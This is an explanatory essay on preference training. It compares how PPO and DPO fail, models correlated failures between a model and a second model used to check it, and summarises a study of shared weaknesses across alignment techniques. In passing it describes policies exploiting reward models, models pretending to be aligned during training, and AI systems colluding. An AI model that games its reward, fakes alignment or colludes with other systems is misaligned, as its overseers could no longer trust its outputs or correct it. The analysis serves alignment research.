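### Exploiting a reward model under PPO

In PPO, unlike in DPO, the policy keeps generating new text for a reward model to score, so it will eventually produce a kind of response that the reward model overrates and learn to produce more of it.

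Rafailov and colleagues distinguish this from a reward model learning a wrong rule from its training data, such as that longer responses are better. Wrong rules affect DPO too, since its implicit reward can learn them from the same pairs. But only a method that samples during training can search for a separate reward model's mistakes. For example, when Meta rewarded predicted heart reactions, it got closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", although the algorithm was not necessarily PPO.

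Over-optimization produces a similar curve in both methods, but for different reasons. PPO finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. DPO can raise the probability of responses that nobody has judged, because its loss is computed only on the responses in the preference pairs. To correct this, a developer using PPO can have people label the overrated responses and then retrain the reward model, whereas one using DPO has to change the pairs, the loss or the length of training.

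Reward models can still be exploited without PPO. Gao and colleagues also found over-optimization when they used the proxy reward model only to pick the best of several responses. Meta's Llama 3 pipeline used a reward model this way before the DPO step, so it was open to both problems, though sampling at most 30 responses per prompt limited the search.

Displacement and reward-model exploitation are the best evidence that the move to DPO changed how models fail. The evidence would be stronger if someone had trained the same model with each method on the refusal data and counted each kind of failure.

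### Why it matters whether failures coincide

Suppose two systems each fail on a share p of prompts, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The chance that both fail on the same prompt is:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two models each fail on 10% of prompts, a correlation of 0.5 between their failures raises the share on which both fail from 1% to 5.5%. Someone who uses the second model to check the first would then miss 55% of the first model's errors, compared with 10% if the failures were independent.

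Two models' failures would be somewhat correlated even if the models had nothing in common, because some prompts are harder than others. If both models always succeed on the same half of the prompts and fail independently on 20% of the rest, each fails on 10% of all prompts and both fail on 2%, which gives a correlation of 0.11. So a positive correlation between two companies' models is not enough to show that their training methods made them alike.

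### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether safety techniques fail together. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases, the same as a single safeguard, if their failures coincided perfectly.

They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

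- The technique is so costly that developers avoid it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or increase suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

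The table counts how many of these conditions threaten each technique, by their assessment:

| Technique | What it involves | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A reward model trained on human judgments | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model judges responses by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
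| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker systems, whose combined ability trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into existing training pipelines, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai find the same weaknesses in human and AI feedback, except that they consider only AI feedback vulnerable to collusion. They conclude that relying on these three techniques together is risky, and that techniques with different weaknesses deserve more research even if they are less reliable individually.

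Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. It covers only a sample of techniques and conditions, and the entries are judgments, not measured failure rates. Some entries are also inconsistent with the text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table.

They don't compare DPO with PPO, but none of their five reasons for doubting human feedback depends on the optimizer. If their assessment is right, replacing PPO with DPO would leave all five weaknesses in place. For example, people would still be unable to judge answers beyond their understanding, and a model could still pretend to be aligned.

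### Pretraining, teachers, judges and the optimizer

Models from different developers can share errors because they started from similar pretrained models, learned from the same teacher models, trained on labels from the same judge, or used the same optimizer. These causes usually occur together, so they are hard to separate.

There is some evidence for the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often trained models give the chosen response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The table gives the results on AlpacaFarm's validation data, adjusted for response length, along with what exact optimization would have achieved at a typical β:

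| Model | Preference training | Pairs in the right order | With exact optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Reinforcement learning | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | Reinforcement learning | 54% | 73% |

All four models rank responses barely better than chance, whichever method their developers used. The researchers traced this largely to the reference models, which already ranked many pairs wrongly. In their DPO experiments, training rarely reversed the order of a pair. A model that ranks responses poorly may still write good ones, and the researchers do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. But the results suggest that models inherit many of their errors from earlier training. If so, two developers who start from the same model could end up with many of the same errors, even if one uses PPO and the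 other DPO. The averages can't confirm this, because the four models may have failed on different pairs.

Versions of Olmo 3 gave themselves wrong names, which suggests that teacher models can pass on errors even when the starting models differ. A shared judge can also make different models converge. Suppose one model gives a certain answer 10% of the time and another gives it 30% of the time. If both developers use a judge that scores this answer 0.5 higher than the alternative, exact optimization at β = 0.1 raises these rates to 94% and 98%. The chance that both models give this answer rises from 3% to 93%, so if it is wrong, both will usually be wrong. With no KL penalty, each would give only the judge's favorite, a result that Raheja and Pochhi call preference collapse. GPT-4's role in UltraFeedback created the conditions for such convergence, but how far real models converged depends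 on their other data and on how closely they approached the optimum.

The optimizer can also create shared failures. Razin and colleagues found displacement in OLMo, Gemma and Llama models, which come from three developers. If several companies used DPO on pairs of near-identical refusals, their models could all become less likely to refuse, even with different pretraining data and judges. A PPO-trained model would probably not have this failure, though it might have learned to exploit its reward model instead. DPO could therefore have made failures more correlated among the models trained with it, and less correlated between those models and PPO-trained ones.

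The average scores from the controlled comparisons of 2024 to 2026 cannot measure these effects. A direct test would train four copies of one model, using DPO and PPO on each of two preference datasets, and record which prompts each copy fails on. If the optimizer matters more than the data, two models trained with the same optimizer on different data should share more errors than two trained with different optimizers on the same data. Repeating each run with another random seed would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2.5 models already come close to this design, since many differ only in their preference data or in whether they were trained with DPO or PPO.
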